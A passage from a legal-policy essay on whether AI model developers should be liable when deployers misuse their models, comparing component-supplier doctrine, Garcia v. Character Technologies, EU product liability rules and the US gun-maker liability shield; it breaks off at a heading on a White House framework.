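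One of the court's reasons was its doubt that manufacturers could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of everything that might be used with their products. Insurers set premiums by estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be. They can do this for bursting valves, but hardly for whatever shipyards may attach to valves over the next forty years. Deployers use general-purpose models in even more varied ways. However, the court cited no evidence from insurers. A developer that provides hosted access can also ask deployers what they are doing, charge the risky ones more and stop serving the worst, and its insurer can revise the premium every year. Open-weight models are more like the valves, because they may remain in use for years without the developer knowing where.

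The court's other reasons don't apply well to hosted access. It said that manufacturers generally have no continuing business relationship with one another, so they cannot press each other to make safer products or share the cost of doing so. It also thought it unfair to hold companies liable for products from which they earned nothing. A developer that rents out a model has a continuing relationship with the deployer and may earn money from every minute of a fraudulent call.

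The valves and pumps also did nothing to release the dust, whereas a model produces the words that deceive the victim. In an earlier case, a worker could sue the makers of power tools over toxic dust from the metal and grinding discs he used with them. The Supreme Court of California distinguished that case because the tools released the dust and were made only for grinding. Like those tools, a model takes an active part in the harm, but nearly all of its conversations are harmless. A developer could fairly read *O'Neil* as protecting suppliers of useful, sound goods, and a victim could fairly read it as protecting suppliers whose goods were merely nearby.

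### Versatile materials and knowledgeable buyers

Two related defences protect companies that sell raw materials in bulk or sell to expert buyers. A California appeal court, quoted by the Judicial Council of California, said that suppliers of versatile goods such as chains, valves and gravel cannot become experts in the "infinite number of finished products" that might contain them. The court listed four factors: whether the material is inherently dangerous, whether the buyer significantly alters it, whether the supplier helped design the end product, and whether the buyer could discover and disclose the hazards.

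In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of California considered how expert buyers affect the duty to warn of a raw asbestos supplier. According to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast May 24, 2016* (2016), a supplier meets its duty to warn the eventual users if it reasonably relies on the buyer to pass the warning on, and has either warned that buyer or sold to a sophisticated buyer that it knows is, or should be, aware of the danger. The court recognised that a raw-material supplier can often do little else, in a passage quoted in the National Law Review's *California Supreme Court Adopts the Sophisticated Intermediary Defense*.

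Warnings do little to prevent fraud, because the fraudster already knows what the phone agent can do and the victim never sees the developer's documents. But reasonable reliance applies quite well to AI developers. A developer might reasonably rely on a large bank with a fraud department to control how its staff use a model. Relying on a small deployer that checks none of its customers is much harder to justify, particularly after the developer has received complaints.

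### Foreseeable misuse and later changes

In product liability, foreseeable misuse still helps determine whether a product is defective, because a manufacturer has to allow for likely misuse as well as intended use. But under *O'Neil*, this is a separate question from whether the defendant supplied the product that did the harm. A developer may therefore have to build safeguards against predictable misuse of its model without being liable whenever a deployer's product is predictably misused.

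Changes made after the sale can end the supplier's liability. Under section 402A of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts, which many states follow, strict liability covers products that reach the user without substantial change. In the Komatsu case, the trial court held that the press was not the proximate cause of the injury, partly because the factory had switched off the light curtain. A deployer that downloads a model and trains away its safeguards does something similar. States differ in how they treat changes that the manufacturer could have foreseen, and this one is easy to foresee because removing safeguards from open weights is cheap.

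When a developer hosts its model, the deployer often fine-tunes it through the developer's service. The developer then carries out the change and can test the result before anyone uses it, so it would be hard to argue that the model was altered after leaving the developer's control.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was the first important attempt to apply the component rule to a language model. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app where people talk with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it at 14, and according to the complaint he became dependent on it and fell in love with a character based on a television series. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

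The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. The complaint says Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that the founders then left to start a company. Google later supplied that company with cloud computing, and in 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men.

Google argued that none of its components had gone into the app. Judge Anne Conway agreed that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". The judge accepted these claims as an allegation that Google had supplied a component.

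For substantial participation, she relied on the cloud partnership. According to the complaint, the app could not have existed without Google's specialised processors. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the car maker, and the court had found that insufficient. As for the defect, Garcia alleged that the model's human-like manner led her son to read too much into what it wrote. The judge found these allegations sufficient for the component claim to proceed.

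The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and ignoring warning signs is not enough. The judge thought that Google's internal research into the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew. She added that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies, whereas in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a Supreme Court case about terrorists' use of social media, the platforms had only offered terrorists the same services as everyone else.

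Google disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, 2025) that it and Character.AI were entirely separate and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer called the decision historic but acknowledged that the court had not decided which side should win.

At this stage, a judge must take the complaint's factual allegations as true and ask only whether they support a plausible claim. Google had not had a chance to prove what it did or didn't supply. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that evidence about later safety fixes, or about how far Google tailored its cloud service, could have changed the result. Goldman also worries that the reasoning could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for products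 built on it. Developers might then stop supplying models to others and sell only their own products. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* likewise describes the case as a warning that courts could draw in the entire supply chain.

The parties settled before the claim was tested against the evidence. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). The January 2026 settlement covered all the defendants, including Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy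 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

### Whether renting out a model would be enough

Section 5 covers "harm to persons or property", so the victims of the phone fraud, who lost only money, would ordinarily recover nothing under it. The rule would apply if someone were injured. Suppose one of the twenty fraudulent firms uses its phone agent to pose as a pharmacy and persuades a patient to replace her heart medicine with a worthless remedy, and she has a heart attack.

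She would first have to show that a defective product harmed her. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, and a bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would settle this by classifying AI systems as products. In *Garcia*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge counted the lack of age checks as part of the design. By the same reasoning, the lack of any check on business customers might be a defect in the deployer's phone service.

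The model would not necessarily be defective. Genuine pharmacies also use phone agents, and a model that announces a call from a pharmacy is working correctly if the deployer is a pharmacy. Only the deployer, or someone who asks the deployer, can find out whether it is. The patient would have a better claim if the model had told her to stop taking a prescribed drug without consulting a doctor. She could argue that a safer model would have refused to give that advice, and that argument would not require her to show that the developer had participated in designing the phone service.

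Without a defect in the model, she would have to prove substantial participation. A developer that sells standard access on the same terms to thousands of deployers has done less than the car-seat maker, which designed its product with the buyer. The developer's help pages and technical support are the sort of advice that section 5 excludes. The answer could change if the developer's engineers adapted the model for telephone sales, wrote the agent's instructions or helped to decide how the service would work. California's courts have allowed a claim against a company that designed a factory bin for a particular site and failed to notice an exposed rotating shaft above it. A developer whose engineers helped to build the phone service without asking who would use it might face a similar claim.

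The narrower reading of *Garcia* is more convincing because the complaint described an unusually close relationship, including shared origins, investment and tailored services. It also fits better with the official comments to section 5. A broader reading is possible because the judge gave great weight to the app's dependence on Google's processors. But every hosted model depends on computing that the developer or its cloud partner supplies. If that dependence were enough, almost all hosted access would count as substantial participation, and little of the general rule would remain.

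The participation test can discourage developers from helping to prevent fraud. A developer that helps a deployer redesign its product to resist fraud risks becoming a participant in the design and losing the protection it would have kept by staying uninvolved. Advising the deployer to check its customers should be safe, but a cautious lawyer might still tell the developer not to get involved. Negligence law handles this better because it would treat a developer's efforts to prevent fraud as evidence of care.

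The rule would be even harder to apply to open weights. A deployer that downloads weights uses the developer's actual model, whereas Judge Conway's remark about technology that Google had made public concerned similar technology. But the developer has no part in the deployer's design. Ramakrishnan also lists open-source release among the activities that product liability may not cover.

### The European Product Liability Directive

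The European Union has settled several of these questions by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly includes software, whether installed or used through the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that publishes model weights to attract customers to its paid services may struggle to rely on that exemption.

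An injured person can sue the manufacturer of a defective finished product. If a defective component made the product defective, the person can also sue the component's manufacturer. The component must have been integrated within the product manufacturer's control, which includes integration that the product manufacturer authorised. Each company is then liable for the whole loss. The patient in the pharmacy example could therefore sue the deployer as manufacturer of the phone service, and also the developer if the model itself was defective.

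In Europe, a component manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the product's defectiveness is due to the product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions. This defence resembles section 5, except that in California the victim must prove that an exception to the supplier's protection applies. That difference could matter a great deal to a victim who cannot find out what happened inside either company. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer.

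*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points to Article 7 of the directive, under which courts judge whether a product is defective by its reasonably foreseeable use and consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble extends foreseeable use to some misuse, such as misuse by children or by a machine operator who loses concentration. These people use a product badly, and the preamble does not suggest that every product must also be impossible for swindlers to exploit.

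The manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable to an injured victim even when a criminal contributed to the injury, for example by exploiting a security flaw. But the product must be defective. If a deployer uses a sound model to set up a fraudulent pharmacy service, the developer is not liable under the directive merely because it could have foreseen the crime. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or to data not used professionally, but not purely financial loss. The original phone-fraud victims would therefore have to rely on their own country's negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

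### When a downstream company becomes the provider

The AI Act sets duties for companies to meet before harm occurs, but it does not give injured people compensation. Article 25 determines who has those duties when a system passes from one company to another. A company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or makes another system high-risk by changing its purpose. For example, a customer that turned a general phone agent into a tool for deciding who gets a loan would become the provider of a high-risk system.

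When another company becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer counts as its provider. The original provider must still cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on the information and assistance they will give. A model developer may therefore have to help a downstream company comply without taking on that company's duties.

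The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Fraud is foreseeable human behaviour, so the definition is broad enough to include deliberate crime. But Article 9, which Blycha and colleagues cite, requires only providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse, and an ordinary sales or customer-service phone agent is not normally high-risk. The Act separately bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to push people into significantly harmful decisions. That ban could apply to the fraudsters and a complicit deployer, but it does not make a developer answer for a deployer's crime simply because the crime was foreseeable.

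## The case for a liability shield, from the law on gun makers

A liability shield ends most negligence cases before a court decides whether the supplier took reasonable care. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 does this for American gun companies, even when a jury might have found them careless. A similar law for AI would protect a developer that could easily have required a deployer to check its customers but did not.

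### The city lawsuits

Shooting victims had sued gun companies for years, and in the late 1990s cities began to sue them too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), Chicago sued 22 makers, 12 shops and four distributors in 1998 for creating a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a whole community. The city cited the extra costs of gun crime to its police, fire department and public hospital. New Orleans objected to the guns' design, arguing that makers had ignored technology that would stop anyone except the registered owner from firing a weapon. Plaintiffs from 30 states eventually brought such suits, and many sought both money and court orders changing how companies distributed guns.

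Some of the suits made progress. Ohio's highest court revived Cincinnati's case in 2002. The next year, a federal court in New York found after a trial that the industry had created a public nuisance, but dismissed the case because the plaintiff, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, was not entitled to bring it. New York's highest court had already refused to find a duty of care in *Hamilton v. Beretta*. A company that sold guns nationally therefore could not be sure what the law required of it.

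### What the Act covers

The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Sec. 7903* (2009) extend the shield to makers, importers and dealers of guns and ammunition, and to their trade associations. The shield also covers component parts, so a company that makes only triggers has the same protection as the company that assembles the gun. It applies to any civil or administrative case that results from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun, whether a victim or a government brings the case and whether they seek compensation, a fine or a court order. An adjacent section of the Code bars such cases from all federal and state courts and required judges to dismiss those already pending on 26 October 2005.

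Six kinds of case are exempt:

- A victim can sue a person whom a court has convicted of transferring a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a serious crime.
- A victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness in itself.
- Under the predicate exception, a victim can sue a maker or seller that knowingly violated a statute on the sale or marketing of guns and so caused the harm.
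- A buyer can sue for breach of contract or warranty in connection with the purchase.
- An injured person can sue over a defect in a gun's design or manufacture if someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- The US Attorney General can bring cases to enforce the main federal gun laws.

The exception for negligent entrustment applies to sellers, which the Act defines as importers, dealers and ammunition sellers, so it does not cover a company that only makes guns. This fits the way guns usually reach the public, because the dealer, not the maker, meets the buyer. Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a guide for lawyers who sue the industry, describes a mother in Missouri who phoned a gun shop and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one, and she used it to kill her father. The mother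 sued for negligent entrustment and won in the state's highest court. A developer that provides hosted access directly is both maker and seller, because it builds the model and chooses which deployers to supply. If lawmakers copied the gun shield for AI, they would have to decide whether such a developer could still face a negligent entrustment claim.

The exception for defective guns has a large gap. If a gun fired because of a deliberate act that was also a crime, the statute treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury. The Illinois Supreme Court applied this rule in 2009 in *Adames v. Beretta*, officially reported as *Adames v. Sheahan*. A 13-year-old boy found his father's Beretta pistol, removed the magazine and assumed the gun was empty. A round was still in the chamber, and he shot and killed his friend. The friend's family argued the pistol should have had a device to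 stop it from firing without its magazine. The court rejected the claim because the boy had deliberately pulled the trigger and a juvenile court had found that he committed involuntary manslaughter, even though he had not meant to hurt anyone.

An equivalent rule for AI would defeat many claims about missing safeguards. The victims in the phone-agent case could not argue that the model should have refused to impersonate a bank, because the fraudster's crime would count as the only cause of their loss.

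### The argument for protecting gun makers

In its findings, Congress relied on the principle that a business selling a lawful product should not be liable for crimes committed with it. The principle applies when the gun worked "as designed and intended" and the criminal chose to misuse it. Noel Francisco, who represented Smith & Wesson in the Supreme Court, told the ABA Journal that his client makes a legal product that millions of Americans buy and use. A spokesman for the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade body, told the Miami Herald that holding gun companies responsible for shootings was like holding a brewer and Ford responsible for drunk driving.

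Supporters also argued, according to the Congressional Research Service, that legal costs could raise gun prices and that a single successful lawsuit might destroy the industry. Honest customers would then lose access to guns along with criminals. The Second Amendment Foundation's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Firearms Industry Lawsuit* (2025) describes such suits as choking off the public's access to guns. Congress also found that blaming an entire industry for harm "solely caused by others" risked destabilising other lawful businesses.

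Congress also objected that the plaintiffs were using courts to get around legislatures. A jury in one state hears from one victim and one company, yet its verdict can change how guns are sold everywhere. A legislature can hear from hunters, police officers and victims, and voters can replace its members if they dislike the result. This argument is persuasive even if some gun makers are careless, because it concerns who should decide what care they owe. It also carries over to AI more easily than the rest of the case for the Act, much of which rests on a constitutional right to own guns that has no direct counterpart for AI models.

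### The reply from opponents

Opponents answered that ordinary law already protected companies that had done nothing wrong. Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Senate that, under traditional principles, people and companies may be liable for their own negligence even if somebody else is also liable. In her view, a criminal's guilt did not excuse a supplier's carelessness. She said the bill would give gun companies an immunity that no other American industry had.

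Opponents of the shield also disputed the danger to the industry, arguing that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved gun companies, the Congressional Research Service reports. Most of these companies were privately owned, so outsiders could not check how much they had spent on lawyers. But the number of suits is a poor measure of the threat, since one city's claim could be worth more than thousands of ordinary injury claims.

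*Hamilton* supports both sides. It suggests courts could stop weak claims without help from Congress, but the gun makers won only after six years of litigation. The shield saves companies most of the legal costs that even a careful company would otherwise have to pay.

Congress could have given gun makers this protection without shielding the worst conduct. Earlier versions of the legislation included an amendment by Senator Carl Levin that would have allowed suits when a company's recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of death or injury. The final Act left it out, so a maker can be grossly careless about where its guns go and still avoid liability unless the victim's claim fits one of the exceptions.

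### How the predicate exception works

The predicate exception takes its name from the underlying, or "predicate", violation that a victim must show. Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception* illustrates it with *Chiapperini v. Gander Mountain* (2014), a case that began when a convicted felon ambushed four firefighters in New York State. The felon could not lawfully own a gun and had obtained his through a straw purchase, in which one person buys a gun for another while claiming to be the real buyer. Representatives of the firefighters sued the shop that sold the gun for negligence and alleged that it had falsified federal sales records. The court allowed the claim to go ahead.

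The victim must first identify a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. Laws written specifically for gun sales clearly qualify, but courts disagree about general laws. In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), a federal appeals court accepted three categories: statutes that expressly regulate guns, statutes that courts have already applied to gun sales, and statutes that clearly implicate gun sales without mentioning them. It held that New York's criminal nuisance law fit none of them. The following year, in *Ileto v. Glock*, another federal appeals court held that California's general negligence and nuisance statutes did not qualify either. But an Indiana appeal court had accepted that state's public nuisance law in 2007. If every general law about careless behaviour counted, the exception would allow almost every lawsuit that the shield otherwise bars.

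The company must also have violated the statute knowingly, which generally means that it knew the relevant facts, not that it knew its conduct was illegal. Courts can treat a company as knowing something if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. In *Cluney v. Brownells* (2025), a 16-year-old had bought from an online seller of gun kits whose website did not ask for or verify buyers' ages. A federal court in Maine found the allegations strong enough to infer that the seller had been wilfully blind to sales to minors. An AI developer that designed its sign-up process to collect as little information as possible about deployers might face a similar argument, if a statute required it to know who they were.

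The violation must also be a proximate cause of the harm. The Act refers here to "a" proximate cause, so the criminal's act can be one too. This is more generous to victims than the rule for defective guns. Some courts ask whether the violation was a substantial factor in the harm, and they often leave that question for trial.

Even then, the victim needs a separate legal claim, such as negligence, because the exception removes the Act's bar on lawsuits without creating a claim. If a shield for AI worked the same way, the phone-fraud victims could try to prove their claim only if a statute required developers to confirm that deployers screened their customers, and the developer knowingly ignored it. Without such a statute, the judge would dismiss the case no matter how cheap the checks were.

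### *Soto v. Bushmaster*

The best-known success under the predicate exception followed the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, in which a gunman killed 20 children and six adults. Victims' families sued companies that made, distributed and sold his Bushmaster rifle. They relied on Connecticut's unfair trade practices law, which covers businesses in general, not just gun companies. They alleged that the companies had advertised the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings" and that the gunman, who had dreamed of joining the army, was especially susceptible to this marketing.

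In 2019, the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the trade practices law was a valid predicate. The court reasoned that governments had traditionally used consumer protection laws to control dangerous advertising, and that Congress must have known this when it passed the Act. It also noted that Congress had been concerned about harm caused solely by others, whereas the families blamed the companies' own advertising. In 2022 the families reached a $73 million settlement with Remington, the main defendant, which had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and 2020.

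Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the gunman. But the ruling shows that a shield with a predicate exception can leave companies exposed to broad laws passed for other purposes. For an AI developer, the obvious risk would be a claim that it had advertised its model to deployers as a means of deceiving people. A claim that it had failed to vet those deployers would be harder to bring under a law on unfair marketing.

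### *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*

A company can also commit a predicate violation by aiding and abetting a crime, which means deliberately helping someone else commit it. Mexico relied on this theory when it sued seven American gun makers in 2021 over violence by drug cartels. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Mexico in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court's first substantive decision on the Act.

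Gun makers generally sell to distributors, which sell to dealers, which sell to the public. Mexico alleged that a small minority of dealers made most of the sales to traffickers, often through straw purchases, and that the makers knew who those dealers were and kept supplying them. It also alleged that the makers had failed to impose controls on their distribution networks, such as bans on bulk sales to individuals or on sales from dealers' homes. Finally, it accused them of designing and marketing guns to appeal to cartels. Colt, for instance, sold a pistol with an image of the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

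Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a person who aids and abets a crime must take some active step to help it and must want it to succeed. Failing to prevent a crime is rarely enough unless the person had an independent duty to act. An ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice merely by knowing that some customers will misuse the goods. Someone can be liable for helping a whole category of crimes, but only if the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".

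She contrasted two earlier cases. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor between 5,000 and 6,000 morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 weaker ones a year. It gave him discounts, pressed him to buy more and kept selling to him after officials warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Court upheld its conviction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack sued social media companies that knew ISIS supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Court dismissed the claim because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had, at most, "stood back and watched".

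Kagan thought Mexico's case was much closer to *Twitter*. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales or the dealers responsible. The makers did not supply any dealers directly, and Mexico had given no good reason to think the makers tracked individual dealers two levels down the chain. By Mexico's own account, their guns went to lawless and law-abiding dealers on the same terms. Failing to police the dealers was an omission. The guns that cartels liked also appealed to many lawful buyers. The Court therefore found that Mexico had plausibly alleged indifference but not assistance, and did not need to decide whether the makers had proximately caused the violence.

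Kagan wrote that such a general accusation set "a high bar", and Mexico had to clear it before it could demand the makers' records. Its claim was weak partly because names were missing, but Kagan also doubted that selling to a known rogue dealer on ordinary terms could ever amount to aiding and abetting.

Two justices wrote separate opinions that could shape later cases. Clarence Thomas suggested that victims might need an earlier court finding that the company had broken the law, which would make the predicate exception far harder to use. Ketanji Brown Jackson emphasised that Mexico had not tied its claims to particular statutory violations. In her view, the Act lets legislatures decide what gun companies must do, and Mexico wanted to "turn the courts into common-law regulators".

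Lower courts have since distinguished the Mexico case when the allegations were more specific. In *Wiley v. Fleet Farm* (2025), a federal court in Minnesota allowed a claim that a shop knew a particular customer was a straw purchaser and sold to him anyway. A New York appeal court allowed a claim against the maker of a magazine lock, whose packaging and videos allegedly showed people how to remove the lock and so turn a lawful rifle into an illegal one. But a federal court in Vermont reversed its earlier decision and dismissed a claim based on a gun company's general sales strategy.

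These cases suggest an AI developer would seldom be an accomplice to a deployer's customers. The developer in the phone-agent case sold standard access and failed to require checks, the kind of omission the Court excused. It would be at more risk of liability if it knew a particular deployer was a front for fraud and then offered that deployer volume discounts or helped it avoid detection. A statute requiring the developer to vet deployers would also change its position by giving it an independent duty to act.

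### Whether *Cox v. Sony* went further

In March 2026 the Supreme Court considered a supplier that had received far more specific warnings. Over about two years, music companies had sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to copy music illegally. In that time Cox cut off 32 subscribers for copying and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its system of warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the copying identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

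The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) overturned the verdict against Cox. Under the majority's rule, a service provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to supply the customer is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a provider could be liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

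The decision narrowed liability for knowingly supplying wrongdoers, but only in copyright law. It did not change negligence law, which does not require the supplier to intend any harm, and it did not interpret the gun Act. A developer accused of helping a fraudulent deployer would still cite the decision as a sign that the Court is reluctant to hold suppliers liable based on what they know about their customers.

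Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. She would have applied the aiding-and-abetting test from the Mexico and *Twitter* cases. She thought Cox had not aided and abetted the infringement, because a notice identified a connection but not who was using it. She gave the example of a regional internet company that buys service from Cox and resells it to thousands of people. Cox knows that some of them will copy music but cannot know which. A model developer may know just as little about a deployer's customers, though it might find out more if it can read the traffic on its own servers.

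Sotomayor also warned about how the majority's rule would affect a safe harbour that Congress created in 1998. The safe harbour protects internet providers from certain copyright claims if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. She argued that a provider would face no realistic risk of liability under the majority's rule even if it abandoned that policy. A safe harbour gives companies a reason to take precautions only if they could be liable without it.

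### State laws on gun sellers

Since the predicate exception covers state statutes, states can create new ways around the shield by passing laws on gun sales. California and New Jersey did so after the *Soto* ruling. New York's 2021 law requires gun companies to use reasonable safeguards against trafficking and theft, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits Against Gun* (2026). It also prohibits them from knowingly or recklessly contributing to dangerous conditions in the state through unlawful conduct. State and local officials and members of the public can sue under the law.

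The National Shooting Sports Foundation and several large gun makers argued that the New York law conflicted with the federal Act. In 2025, a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that a state law specifically about gun companies fell within the predicate exception. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal on 15 June 2026. Everytown Law's *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James* (2026) welcomed the decision for preserving New York's requirement for "reasonable business controls". But the refusal does not endorse the appeals court's ruling. Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court's Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* points out that the industry had challenged the whole law before anyone enforced it, so a company can still argue that the Act bars a particular lawsuit.

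A requirement to use reasonable controls is hard to distinguish from a duty of care, so New York's legislature has in effect imposed some of the liability that the state's highest court rejected in *Hamilton*. The main difference is that elected lawmakers, not judges, created the duty. That answers the objection that courts were making policy, but it gives companies little certainty, because a jury may still have to decide which controls were reasonable.

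Supporters of the shield want Congress to close this gap. A U.S. Senate discussion draft, the *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would allow a suit based on a state law only if that law was equivalent to the main federal gun and export laws and imposed "specific and concrete obligations". A requirement to record every buyer's name might still support a lawsuit, but a requirement to take reasonable care over buyers would not. The bill would also exclude any claim based on nuisance or negligence, override state laws that allow suits over criminal misuse, and let a company that won under the shield recover its legal fees.

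### The licences and checks beneath the shield

Congress gave gun companies immunity but kept them regulated in other ways. Its findings describe the trade as already "heavily regulated" by federal, state and local laws. Gun makers, importers and dealers must hold a federal licence to qualify for the shield.

Dealers must also follow a set procedure for each sale. The buyer fills in part of a federal form and certifies that they are the real buyer, and a false answer is a crime. The dealer runs a background check, completes its own part of the form and must stop the sale if it has reasonable cause to believe the law bars the buyer from having a gun. The dealer then keeps the record, so if police later recover the gun at a crime scene, officials can trace it from the maker through the distributor and dealer to the first retail buyer.

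Under the predicate exception, a dealer that knowingly falsifies a sales record can lose the shield's protection, so it has a reason beyond the risk of prosecution to keep accurate records. If lawmakers gave AI developers a similar shield without requiring any licensing, customer checks or records, the developers would have more protection than gun companies do.

Federal gun law does much more to control a dealer's sale to a customer than a maker's choice of distributors and dealers. It permits the bulk sales and sales from home that Mexico wanted the makers to prohibit. In the AI supply chain, the dealer's sale is closer to a deployer signing up a user than to a developer signing up a deployer.

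### Evidence of the shield's effects

There is little direct evidence of how the Act has changed companies' behaviour. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 study by Mark Gius, which found that the Act increased handgun production and sales but had minimal effect on sales of long guns. This effect is difficult to isolate because the Act took effect nationwide on a single day, leaving no states without the shield for comparison. Elections, fear of crime and new state laws also affect gun sales.

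Even if the estimate is right, its meaning is disputed. Congress wanted to preserve the supply of guns for lawful purposes, so supporters of the shield could treat higher sales as a success. Opponents could reply that companies sell more when they do not have to pay for the harm. Production and sales figures cannot settle this because they do not measure how many of the extra guns went to criminals or whether makers became less careful about their dealers.

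The Act seems to have reduced lawsuits, but it is unclear by how much. Everytown Law says the Act discouraged litigation for nearly two decades and led courts to dismiss some deserving cases, but it represents plaintiffs and gives no count. It also lists cases that succeeded despite the Act, mostly against dealers. In January 2026, for example, a jury returned a $10.5 million verdict against Walmart, which had sold a gun to an employee who allegedly showed obvious signs of mental illness and intoxication.

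The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms reported in 2000 that about 1.2 per cent of dealers accounted for 57 per cent of the crime guns traced to active dealers in 1998. If those dealers were careless or crooked, gun makers could cut off much of the illegal supply by barring distributors from selling to those few shops. The liability shield weakens their financial reason to do so.

Police may trace many guns to a shop because it sells many guns or is close to a city with a lot of crime. The Supreme Court made this point about a newspaper's list of the 12 dealers that had sold the most guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes. Police also do not trace every gun they recover. A maker would need to compare each dealer's traces with its sales and location to tell a careless shop from a busy one.

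## Proposals to shield AI developers and bills to expose them

No federal statute protects AI developers from lawsuits over other people's misuse the way the 2005 Act protects gun makers. The White House, a Republican senator and OpenAI have all supported some form of protection. Since 2025, other politicians have proposed bills that would make developers easier to sue.

### Andrew Ng and the electric motor

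Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued against holding developers responsible for misuse in 2024, when he opposed a California bill about catastrophic harm from the largest models. He used the analogy of an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, so a law holding the maker responsible for bombs would demand the impossible. In Ng's view, safety is a property of the application, not the technology inside it, so lawmakers should regulate products such as the blender rather than the motor. For AI, that would mean holding the deployer responsible for its product and exempting the developer of the underlying model.

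The argument for Ng's rule is strongest when the danger depends on context, as with a phone agent that says it is calling from a bank. It is weaker for dangerous knowledge. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, every application built on it may offer the same help, and one safeguard in the model could replace thousands of safeguards in applications. The rule would also protect a developer that kept supplying a deployer it knew was a front for criminals, because the fraud would still come from the application.

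Ball raises another difficulty in Hyperdimensional. An AI system might cost an outsider money because of a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the system reads. The business using the system may have had no way to foresee this. If nobody can sue the developer either, the outsider may have no one to sue.

### The White House framework

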